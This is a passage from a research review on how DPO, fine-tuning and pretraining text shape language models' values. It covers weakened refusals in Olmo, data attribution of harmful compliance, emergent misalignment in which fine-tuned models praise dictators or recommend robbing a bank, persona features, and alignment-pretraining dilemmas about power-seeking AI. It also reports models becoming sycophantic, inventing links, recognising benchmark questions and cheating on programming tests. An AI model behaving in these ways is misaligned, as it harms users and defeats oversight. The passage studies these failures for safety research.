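Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90 percent of the time, gives vague advice 5 percent of the time and gives detailed instructions the other 5 percent. Every training pair ranks vague advice above detailed instructions, and DPO multiplies the odds of vague advice over detailed instructions by 7.4. The table shows two models with this increase.

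| | Refusal | Vague advice | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Training suppresses the instructions | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Training promotes the vague advice | 68% | 28% | 4% |

The two trained models have identical DPO loss, and both learned from pairs that favour the safer response. Yet one complies with about 6 percent of harmful requests and the other with about 32 percent. Whether training produces one or the other depends on how the network generalises and on the path training takes. Olmo evidently moved towards compliance.

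The experiment on bold headings gave the opposite result. That model also started above both responses in its pairs, but training made it use even more headings. The results probably differ because the number of headings lies on a single scale, so a preference for three over two carries over to a preference for more headings in general. Refusing is a separate kind of response, so a preference for mild compliance over full compliance need not carry over to it.

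The same mechanism may explain a delta learning result that differences alone could not. In one of Geng and colleagues' experiments, the larger Llama model resisted jailbreaks better than the smaller one, yet the student became easier to jailbreak. Before training, the student had been more resistant than both models that wrote its pairs, just as Olmo had been safer than both responses in the harmlessness data. Predicting how size-ordered pairs will affect refusals therefore requires measuring how often the larger model, the smaller model, and the student before training each refuse.

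### Reversing the pairs

If a change in values came entirely from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, swapping their labels should roughly reverse the change. The researchers tested this by training the SFT model on 16,000 of Olmo's preference pairs, once with the original labels and once with every label reversed.

In the run with reversed labels, the values associated with refusal rose clearly, and refusal scores described the changes well. In the run with the original labels, the changes were smaller and harder to predict. The researchers conclude that making this model safer is easier than undoing the safety it learned in SFT.

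That conclusion is plausible, but the reversed labels also rewarded the answers of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and the answers that GPT-4.1 had scored lowest. A model trained on such answers may refuse more because it has become less capable or less responsive to instructions, and the value test would still record a rise in safety. Comparing how often the two models refuse harmless requests would help separate these explanations. Whatever the cause, the labels alone do not determine the size of the effect, because the pairs and the starting model were the same in both runs.

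### Predicting which features training will change

Bhalla and colleagues, at Goodfire, made a similar kind of prediction about concepts in the text instead of value rankings. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a few active features out of a large number. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as religious doctrine or the standard wording of a refusal. The prediction works as follows:

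1. Group related features into concepts.
2. Group the preference pairs by the concepts that occur in either response, without regard to which response the label favours.
3. For each feature, count +1 if it appears only in the chosen response, −1 if it appears only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise.
4. Average these counts over the features in a concept, and compare the average inside each group of pairs with the average outside it.

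Suppose that refusal wording appears only in the chosen response in 10 percent of one group's pairs, and only in the rejected response in 30 percent. The average is then −0.2. If the average elsewhere is zero, the method predicts that DPO will make refusals rarer on subjects like those in the group. Comparing the group with other pairs removes differences that run through the whole dataset, such as longer chosen responses.

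The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on Olmo 3's SFT and DPO data and measured how often each concept appeared in its answers before and after DPO. The predictions explained 90 percent of the variation in the measured changes (R² = 0.9). A variant that predicts how answers to particular kinds of prompt will change explained 58 percent. The lower figure is not very surprising, because many of those groups of prompts make up only about 0.1 percent of the data.

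An R² of 0.9 is much higher than Sun and colleagues' correlation implies, but the task was easier. Bhalla and colleagues tested the model on prompts from its own training data, where DPO directly rewards the features of the chosen responses. Sun and colleagues measured values on separate queries that describe dilemmas. Many of the prominent features in the Goodfire study were also stylistic, such as formatting and an assistant-like tone. The result is good evidence that DPO teaches whatever distinguishes the chosen responses, but weaker evidence that one can predict a model's values in new situations.

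### Weaker refusals and the pairs behind them

As the analysis predicted, DPO on Olmo's preference data weakened refusals in two Llama and two Olmo models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The models refused fewer harmful requests, but also fewer harmless ones, so part of the change was an improvement.

The researchers traced some of the harmful change to pairs in which the chosen response complied with a dangerous request and the rejected response declined it. In one example from Ai2, the trained model became more likely to answer requests for dangerous instructions inside a fictional story. Because the analysis covers the whole mixture, it does not show how many of the responsible pairs came from the size rule and how many from the judge.

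Bhalla and colleagues then tried several ways to prevent the loss of refusals. Reward shaping worked most consistently. It replaces the implicit reward r with

r′ = r − λs,

where s measures how strongly a response shows an unwanted concept and λ sets the size of the correction. Of the methods they tried, only this one fairly reliably increased refusals of harmful requests across the four models without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. A larger λ could take the model beyond its original level of caution, whereas filtering could only remove what the pairs taught. Inoculation prompting, which had suppressed deliberately planted traits, brought no consistent improvement here.

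Narrower behaviours were harder to prevent. The researchers predicted from their analysis that DPO would make the model more sycophantic about speculative physics, more willing to write questionable fan fiction and more likely to invent web links on sensitive subjects. They also predicted that the model would learn to recognise benchmark questions. All four predictions were correct, but the researchers' interventions produced a statistically reliable reduction only in invented links.

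Removing pairs can fail, as it did with the fan fiction. After the researchers filtered out the relevant preference pairs, DPO still made the model more willing to write such stories. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data, which a search limited to the preference data would miss. DPO on other pairs that rewarded related writing may have strengthened a habit the model had already learned from those examples.

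Sycophancy may follow a similar pattern. On general sycophancy benchmarks, the Llama model already scored high after SFT, and DPO changed its scores only slightly. In the earlier Olmo 3 study, by contrast, sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO. The two studies trained different models, and the Olmo test measured only how often the model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, which is one form of sycophancy.

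### Can activations reveal values learned in ordinary training?

Most of this evidence depends on reading traits from a model's activations, and researchers often test such methods on models with planted traits. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, examined whether those tests are too easy. They planted three harmless quirks in a small Olmo 2 model, including a preference for Italian food. They made some versions by fine-tuning a finished model on examples of the quirk, and others by working the quirk into Olmo's original DPO data and repeating DPO training.

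The researchers adjusted training so that each quirk appeared about equally often in all its versions. With four methods of reading activations, the quirk was often harder to detect when it came from the DPO stage, and harder still in students that had learned it from another model's responses. The pattern varied with the quirk and the method, and the researchers tested for traits in finished models, not for the data behind them. But a method that easily detects planted traits may still miss values that a model picked up from ordinary preference pairs or from a teacher. Retraining on edited data is therefore a more reliable check than a plausible reading of the activations.

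### Removing and swapping pairs in Olmo 2

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri ran such a check on a behaviour that nobody had planted. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model often complied with harmful requests when they included a formatting instruction. It always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95 percent of the time when the user added "no more than 50 words". The SFT version refused both requests every time.

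Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts on which the SFT model refused and the DPO model complied. They averaged the difference in activations between the two models' responses to get a direction for the behaviour. They then ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between the chosen and rejected responses matched this direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen response typically complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected response declined it.

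The researchers retrained the SFT model on edited versions of the data and tested it on 120 harmful requests from real conversations.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels in those 30,000 pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a response from any of four models | 84% |

Removing 8 percent of the pairs eliminated most of the behaviour, with no measurable loss in mathematics or instruction following. The method did better than a gradient-based ranking and a language-model judge when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but not when they removed the smallest number they tried. Applying it to the full dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for the judge.

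Swapping the labels worked better than removing the pairs, probably for the same reason that replacing Gemini's demonstrations worked better than deleting them. Swapping slightly reduced the model's math performance, and both changes made it refuse harmless requests a little more often.

The largest fall came from removing models instead of individual pairs. Twenty models had written the responses. For each one, the researchers calculated the share of its chosen responses that appeared in the 3,000 top-ranked pairs, then dropped the four models with the highest shares. The comparison is uneven because dropping four models would remove about 37 percent of the pairs if all twenty had contributed equally, while removing pairs by rank took out 8 percent. Different ranking methods also picked different sets of four, so the result does not identify those models as the only source. Still, it suggests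 that a developer can reduce an unwanted behaviour by choosing which models write the responses, a choice that size-ordered training depends on.

The developers built these pairs from responses that GPT-4o had scored, using the top-scoring response as the chosen one and a random other response as the rejected one. The experiment therefore shows that researchers can trace a loss of refusals to particular pairs and largely reverse it, but it does not show that the loss required a judge. The rise in unsafe answers during Olmo 3 Think's DPO stage suggests that a judge was not necessary.

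Xiao and Aranguri grouped test prompts with the Olmo 2 training pairs they most resembled. In one group, the model had begun to answer harmful requests, even though the chosen responses in the matching pairs were refusals. Either the pairs that favoured compliance outweighed these pairs, or the model generalised from them in an unexpected way. Retraining without these pairs would show whether they had held the behaviour back or contributed to it.

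## How much the base model's training text explains

In most of the cases so far, the training data contained some trace of the value the model learned, even if only a slight bias in a list of numbers. Emergent misalignment is harder to explain because a model that learns one narrow bad habit from its demonstrations also behaves badly in ways that none of them show. This broader behaviour most likely comes from what the base model learned from its pretraining text.

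### Insecure code and its controls

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with code that contained security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answers that had nothing to do with code.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), a judge model with no part in the training scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so nonsense did not count. The rate of misaligned answers was 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

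In a control run, the prompts asked for the insecure code as material for a security course. The responses were nearly identical, but most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Insecure code therefore causes broad misalignment only when the request didn't ask for it, which is also why inoculation prompting works.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the experiment to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o wrote correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to 6,000 questions on each subject. Training on either kind of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the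 ordinary one, so the effect does not depend on safety training.

Results with other models vary. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that insecure code consistently misaligned only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In Nadaf's experiments with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the security-course version produced slightly *more* misaligned answers (4.5 to 8.0 percent) than the ordinary version (1.8 to 5.2 percent). Bad advice is more effective than insecure code at misaligning small models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17 and 35 percent of their answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4 percent after training on good advice.

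### Fine-tuning as a choice among characters

The persona selection hypothesis came up earlier as a possible reason why unwanted traits survive filtering. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, develop it into a general account of AI assistants. The full statement in *The Persona Selection Model* has four premises:

1. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, or personas, and gives each some probability of being the assistant.
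2. Each post-training example is evidence about which character the assistant is. Characters who would have given that response become more probable, and the others less.
3. The result is still a distribution over characters, so the conversation itself can shift it further.
4. The assistant's character largely determines how the finished system behaves.

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the character explains everything a model does, and they accept that post-training can also teach new skills.

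The second premise is Bayes' rule. If P(c) is the probability of character c before training on prompt x and response y, then

P(c|x,y) ∝ P(c) · P(y|x,c).

Suppose the base model makes the assistant 90 percent likely to be conscientious, 9.9 percent likely to be careless and 0.1 percent likely to be malicious. When nobody asks for insecure code, these characters write it 1, 25 and 50 percent of the time, respectively. Each example of unrequested insecure code doubles the odds that the assistant is malicious rather than careless, and after ten examples the probability that it is malicious is 91 percent. If the user wants flawed code for a course, all three characters supply it, so the probabilities stay the same.

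The outcome depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If careless programmers wrote such code as often as malicious ones, carelessness would remain 99 times as probable as malice after any number of examples. In the discussion of *The Persona Selection Model*, one reader similarly objected that most people who write insecure code mean well, so the account could also have explained the result if the fine-tuned models had stayed harmless. One of the three researchers replied that the training examples insert flaws for no apparent reason, which is unusual for well-meaning programmers. The reader disagreed, saying that many programmers take such shortcuts.

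In another experiment, the opposite result would have been harder for the account to explain. A model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for instance saying there were 38 US states. The reader admitted that this case fits the account better, but still wanted predictions made in advance.

Taken literally, Bayes' rule also predicts too large an effect. After 6,000 examples, even slight evidence of malice in each should make the malicious character almost certain, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers at most 20 percent of the time. So either fine-tuning updates the model far less than the rule would, or the code is extremely weak evidence of malice.

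### Characters in the activations

If fine-tuning selects an existing character, the model should represent that character before fine-tuning starts. Wang and colleagues looked for such representations with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Bhalla and colleagues used on Olmo's preference pairs. They fitted it to GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text, which gave 2.1 million features. They then found the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice, and added each of these to the original model's activations to see which ones caused misalignment.

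The strongest feature was the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave well again. According to Marks and colleagues, the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. They also cite Lu and others, who found a direction that separates assistant-like characters from other characters in both base models and finished assistants.

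Marks and colleagues note that this evidence may be biased. Features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those that post-training creates. If so, researchers would mostly find the kind of feature the account predicts.

Nadaf tested the persona account against a rival account, which holds that behaviour changes broadly as a by-product of optimisation. Training on bad code changes whatever weights help with bad code, and some of those weights also happen to affect other behaviour. To find a representation of character that predates the training, Nadaf gave the Qwen model identical responses under two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a cautious one, and recorded the difference in activations. The differences for four unrelated subjects, including code, lay in largely overlapping directions.

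Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the misalignment rate from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4 percent. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects also increased misalignment. The persona account predicts this, because someone who gives bad advice on everything is more likely to be malicious than someone who gives bad advice on only one subject.

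Two details weaken the case. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the removal may simply have prevented the training from working. Nadaf also started from a finished assistant rather than a base model, so post-training could have created the directions.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* gives some reason to suspect that post-training plays a role, since models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more (a correlation of −0.60). But that correlation is hard to interpret, because a well-aligned model also has more room to deteriorate.

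### From features to web documents

Vetter and colleagues asked what kind of pretraining text these features correspond to. Their method has three steps:

1. Train one copy of a model on harmful advice and another on good advice in the same field, and find the features that are more active in the harmful copy.
2. Keep the features that cause misalignment when added to the well-behaved copy. About 20 percent of the candidates did so.
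3. Score each document in a large collection by the feature's average activation over its tokens, and read the 1,000 documents with the highest scores.

In symbols, the score of document y for feature i is

Z_i(y) = (1/|y|) Σ_t a_i(y_t),

where |y| is the number of tokens and a_i(y_t) the feature's activation at token t. Unlike an influence function, this score involves no gradients and makes no estimate of what would happen if the document were missing.

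Some features responded most to descriptions of fictional villains, many from fan sites. Others responded to accounts of domination and coercive control, including first-person reports of abuse. A third group responded to text on varied subjects that shared a mocking or cynical tone, or a theme of getting around restrictions. Much of this text is harmless in itself, but a description of a villain, or a victim's account of an abuser, still teaches a model how such a person talks.

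The scores are correlational, so a document can activate a feature strongly without having helped to create it. A newly written villain's speech would do so, for example, even though the model never trained on it. The developers of the four models have not published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues used a million web pages from Olmo 3's data as a substitute. They drew equal numbers of pages from 24 topics, so their sample can't be used to estimate how common strongly activating pages are in real training data.

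They then tested whether the documents could cause misalignment. They took the 50,000 top-scoring documents for a feature, used language models to filter them for quality and misaligned content, and kept 1,000. In one version of the training data, GPT-4o-mini cleaned up the human-written text while preserving its meaning. In another, it used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after training at the same learning rate.

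| Training data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Synthetic answers based on those documents | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| Synthetic answers based on random documents | 3.8% | 4.0% |

Vetter and colleagues conclude that the human-written documents do not reliably cause misalignment but synthetic answers based on them do. The difference between the last two rows suggests that the content of the documents matters as well as the format. The synthetic data also caused misalignment across models. At a lower learning rate, Gemma 2 gave misaligned answers 10.8 percent of the time after training on answers based on Gemma 3's documents.

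The comparison with human-written text is less clear than the table suggests. Training on web pages made 73 percent of Gemma 2's answers incoherent, and incoherent answers cannot count as misaligned. Among its coherent answers, about 8.6 percent were misaligned, compared with 7.5 percent after training on the synthetic data. For Gemma 3, the synthetic data still led to a higher rate of misalignment (11.5 percent against 6.7 percent). Web pages may therefore produce fewer misaligned answers partly because they damage the model's ability to answer questions.

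One possible explanation is that the model learned the villain character in pretraining, and fine-tuning only attaches it to the assistant's role. An answer written in the assistant's format would make that link more directly than a web page would. But model-written text could also carry hidden signals of the kind found in subliminal learning. Having people write the same answers in the same format would help separate the two explanations.

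### Changing the pretraining text

Researchers can directly test how documents affect a model by removing or adding them before pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a list of keywords to flag documents about AI, which made up 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, and replaced them with other documents. Two more models were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

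The test had 4,174 dilemmas with two options, such as whether an AI should make its successor loyal to itself or to its developers. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of these. The other 1,503 were held out to see whether the effect would generalise.

All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO, based on Olmo 3's. This post-training probably involved an AI judge, since a GPT model had scored about half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, but it cannot explain the differences between the models because they all received it. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option on the held-out dilemmas. The last row is for a model that was trained on the documents about badly behaved AI only in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining.

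| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model | After post-training, no system prompt | After post-training, "You are an AI assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.6% | 29.2% | 38.8% |
| Mostly filtered out | 21.7% | 24.6% | 25.7% |
| Good behaviour added | 5.9% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 40.1% | 19.0% | 19.1% |
| Bad behaviour added at the end | 67.9% | 39.0% | 42.6% |

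Adding good behaviour lowered the base model's rate by 33.7 points. After post-training, the difference was 19.6 points without a system prompt, or 58 percent of the original, and 29.2 points with the prompt "You are an AI assistant", or 87 percent. The second comparison is fairer because the prompts for the base models also described the model as an AI. Filtering had a smaller effect, of which 26 percent remained without the system prompt and 73 percent with it. Only 35 percent of the harm from documents added at the end remained without the system prompt, and 13 percent with it.

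A system prompt calling the model an AI assistant raised the misaligned share by almost 10 points for the model trained on ordinary text, but by only 1 point for the filtered model. This is what we would expect if the web's descriptions of AI were shaping the assistant's character. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining does not fit this explanation, because the system prompt made no difference to it and it behaved better after post-training than the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in post-training.

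Much of the effect survived partly because few of the post-training examples dealt with deception or the pursuit of power, which were the subjects of the dilemmas. The safety examples were mostly about misuse, such as requests for toxic or dangerous content. In the Gemini experiments, the new responses did address date confusion, and changing the teacher was enough to remove it. Training on demonstrations about power and deception might therefore have removed much more of the difference between the models tested on the dilemmas.

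Even in these experiments, post-training removed most of the differences in personality traits such as narcissism. Fiction about kind and loyal AI companions improved the base models much less than documents about the same sort of dilemma as the test. The researchers trained each model only once because of the cost. Two-option questions also may not predict what a model would do in practice.

A smaller experiment in *Graft organisms* tested whether a value learned at one stage of training can be transferred to another. Researchers taught several Olmo 3 checkpoints a concern for animal welfare using small sets of added weights, then attached those weights to the finished chat model. Weights trained on the SFT version worked as well as ones trained on the chat model, while weights trained on the checkpoint from the end of the main pretraining stage had almost no effect. This suggests that later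 training changes how a model represents such values. It does not show that post-training erases them, because the chat model never went through post-training with that checkpoint's added weights in place.

*Alignment Pretraining* also tested the persona account of emergent misalignment by fine-tuning the four main models, after post-training, on bad medical, financial or sports advice. All four became broadly misaligned with every dataset, and no version of the pretraining text gave consistent protection. If the malicious character came from stories about evil machines, the filtered model should have been more resistant. It may not have been because, as in Vetter and colleagues' documents, the relevant text was largely about human and fictional villains, which a filter for AI would mostly leave in place. The direct test would filter out or add documents about villains in general before pretraining,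 but Vetter and colleagues could not afford to do this.

### Whether good behaviour spreads in the same way

If training on bad advice about one subject can make a model worse in general, training on good advice might make it better. Wang and colleagues found some evidence of this with ordinary SFT. Training a misaligned model on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment, even when the examples were unrelated to the misalignment. But this restored a character the model had shortly before, which may be much easier than improving on that character.

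In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (OpenAI, 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tried to improve a model that was not misaligned to begin with. They used reinforcement learning with a reward that scored responses against written criteria for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. This training involved judgment, because someone chose the traits and the reward assessed every response, but it can still show whether a trait learned in one setting spreads to others.

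The researchers replaced 5 percent of a standard training mixture with conversations designed to teach the traits. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 tests than a model trained for equally long on the standard mixture, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

In a stricter version, all the added conversations were about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects. For instance, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40 on programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. On questions from the research on emergent misalignment, one score rose significantly, from 0.94 to 0.98, but the increase from 0.84 to 0.88 on another test could be due to chance.

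The improvement came from the reward rather than the prompts. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the conversations from the main experiment but rewarded general helpfulness, none of the ten tests they examined improved significantly, compared with seven under the original reward. Greater caution explains part of the gain, since refusals on the alignment tests rose from 13.2 to 23.9 percent. But on prompts that neither model refused, the model trained with the original reward still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

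These results fit the idea that pretraining links good traits, so that strengthening some strengthens others. But the researchers did not vary the pretraining text, so the results do not show that the links come from pretraining. The links may also be fairly loose, since scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only 0.11 across OpenAI's models.

The trained model also resisted emergent misalignment better, which none of the changes to pretraining text had achieved. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, its score on a test of general misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model from before reinforcement learning. But the comparison model had also missed the standard mixture that made up 95 percent of the training, so any long period of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect. Repeating the fine-tuning on the model trained only on the standard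 mixture would settle this.
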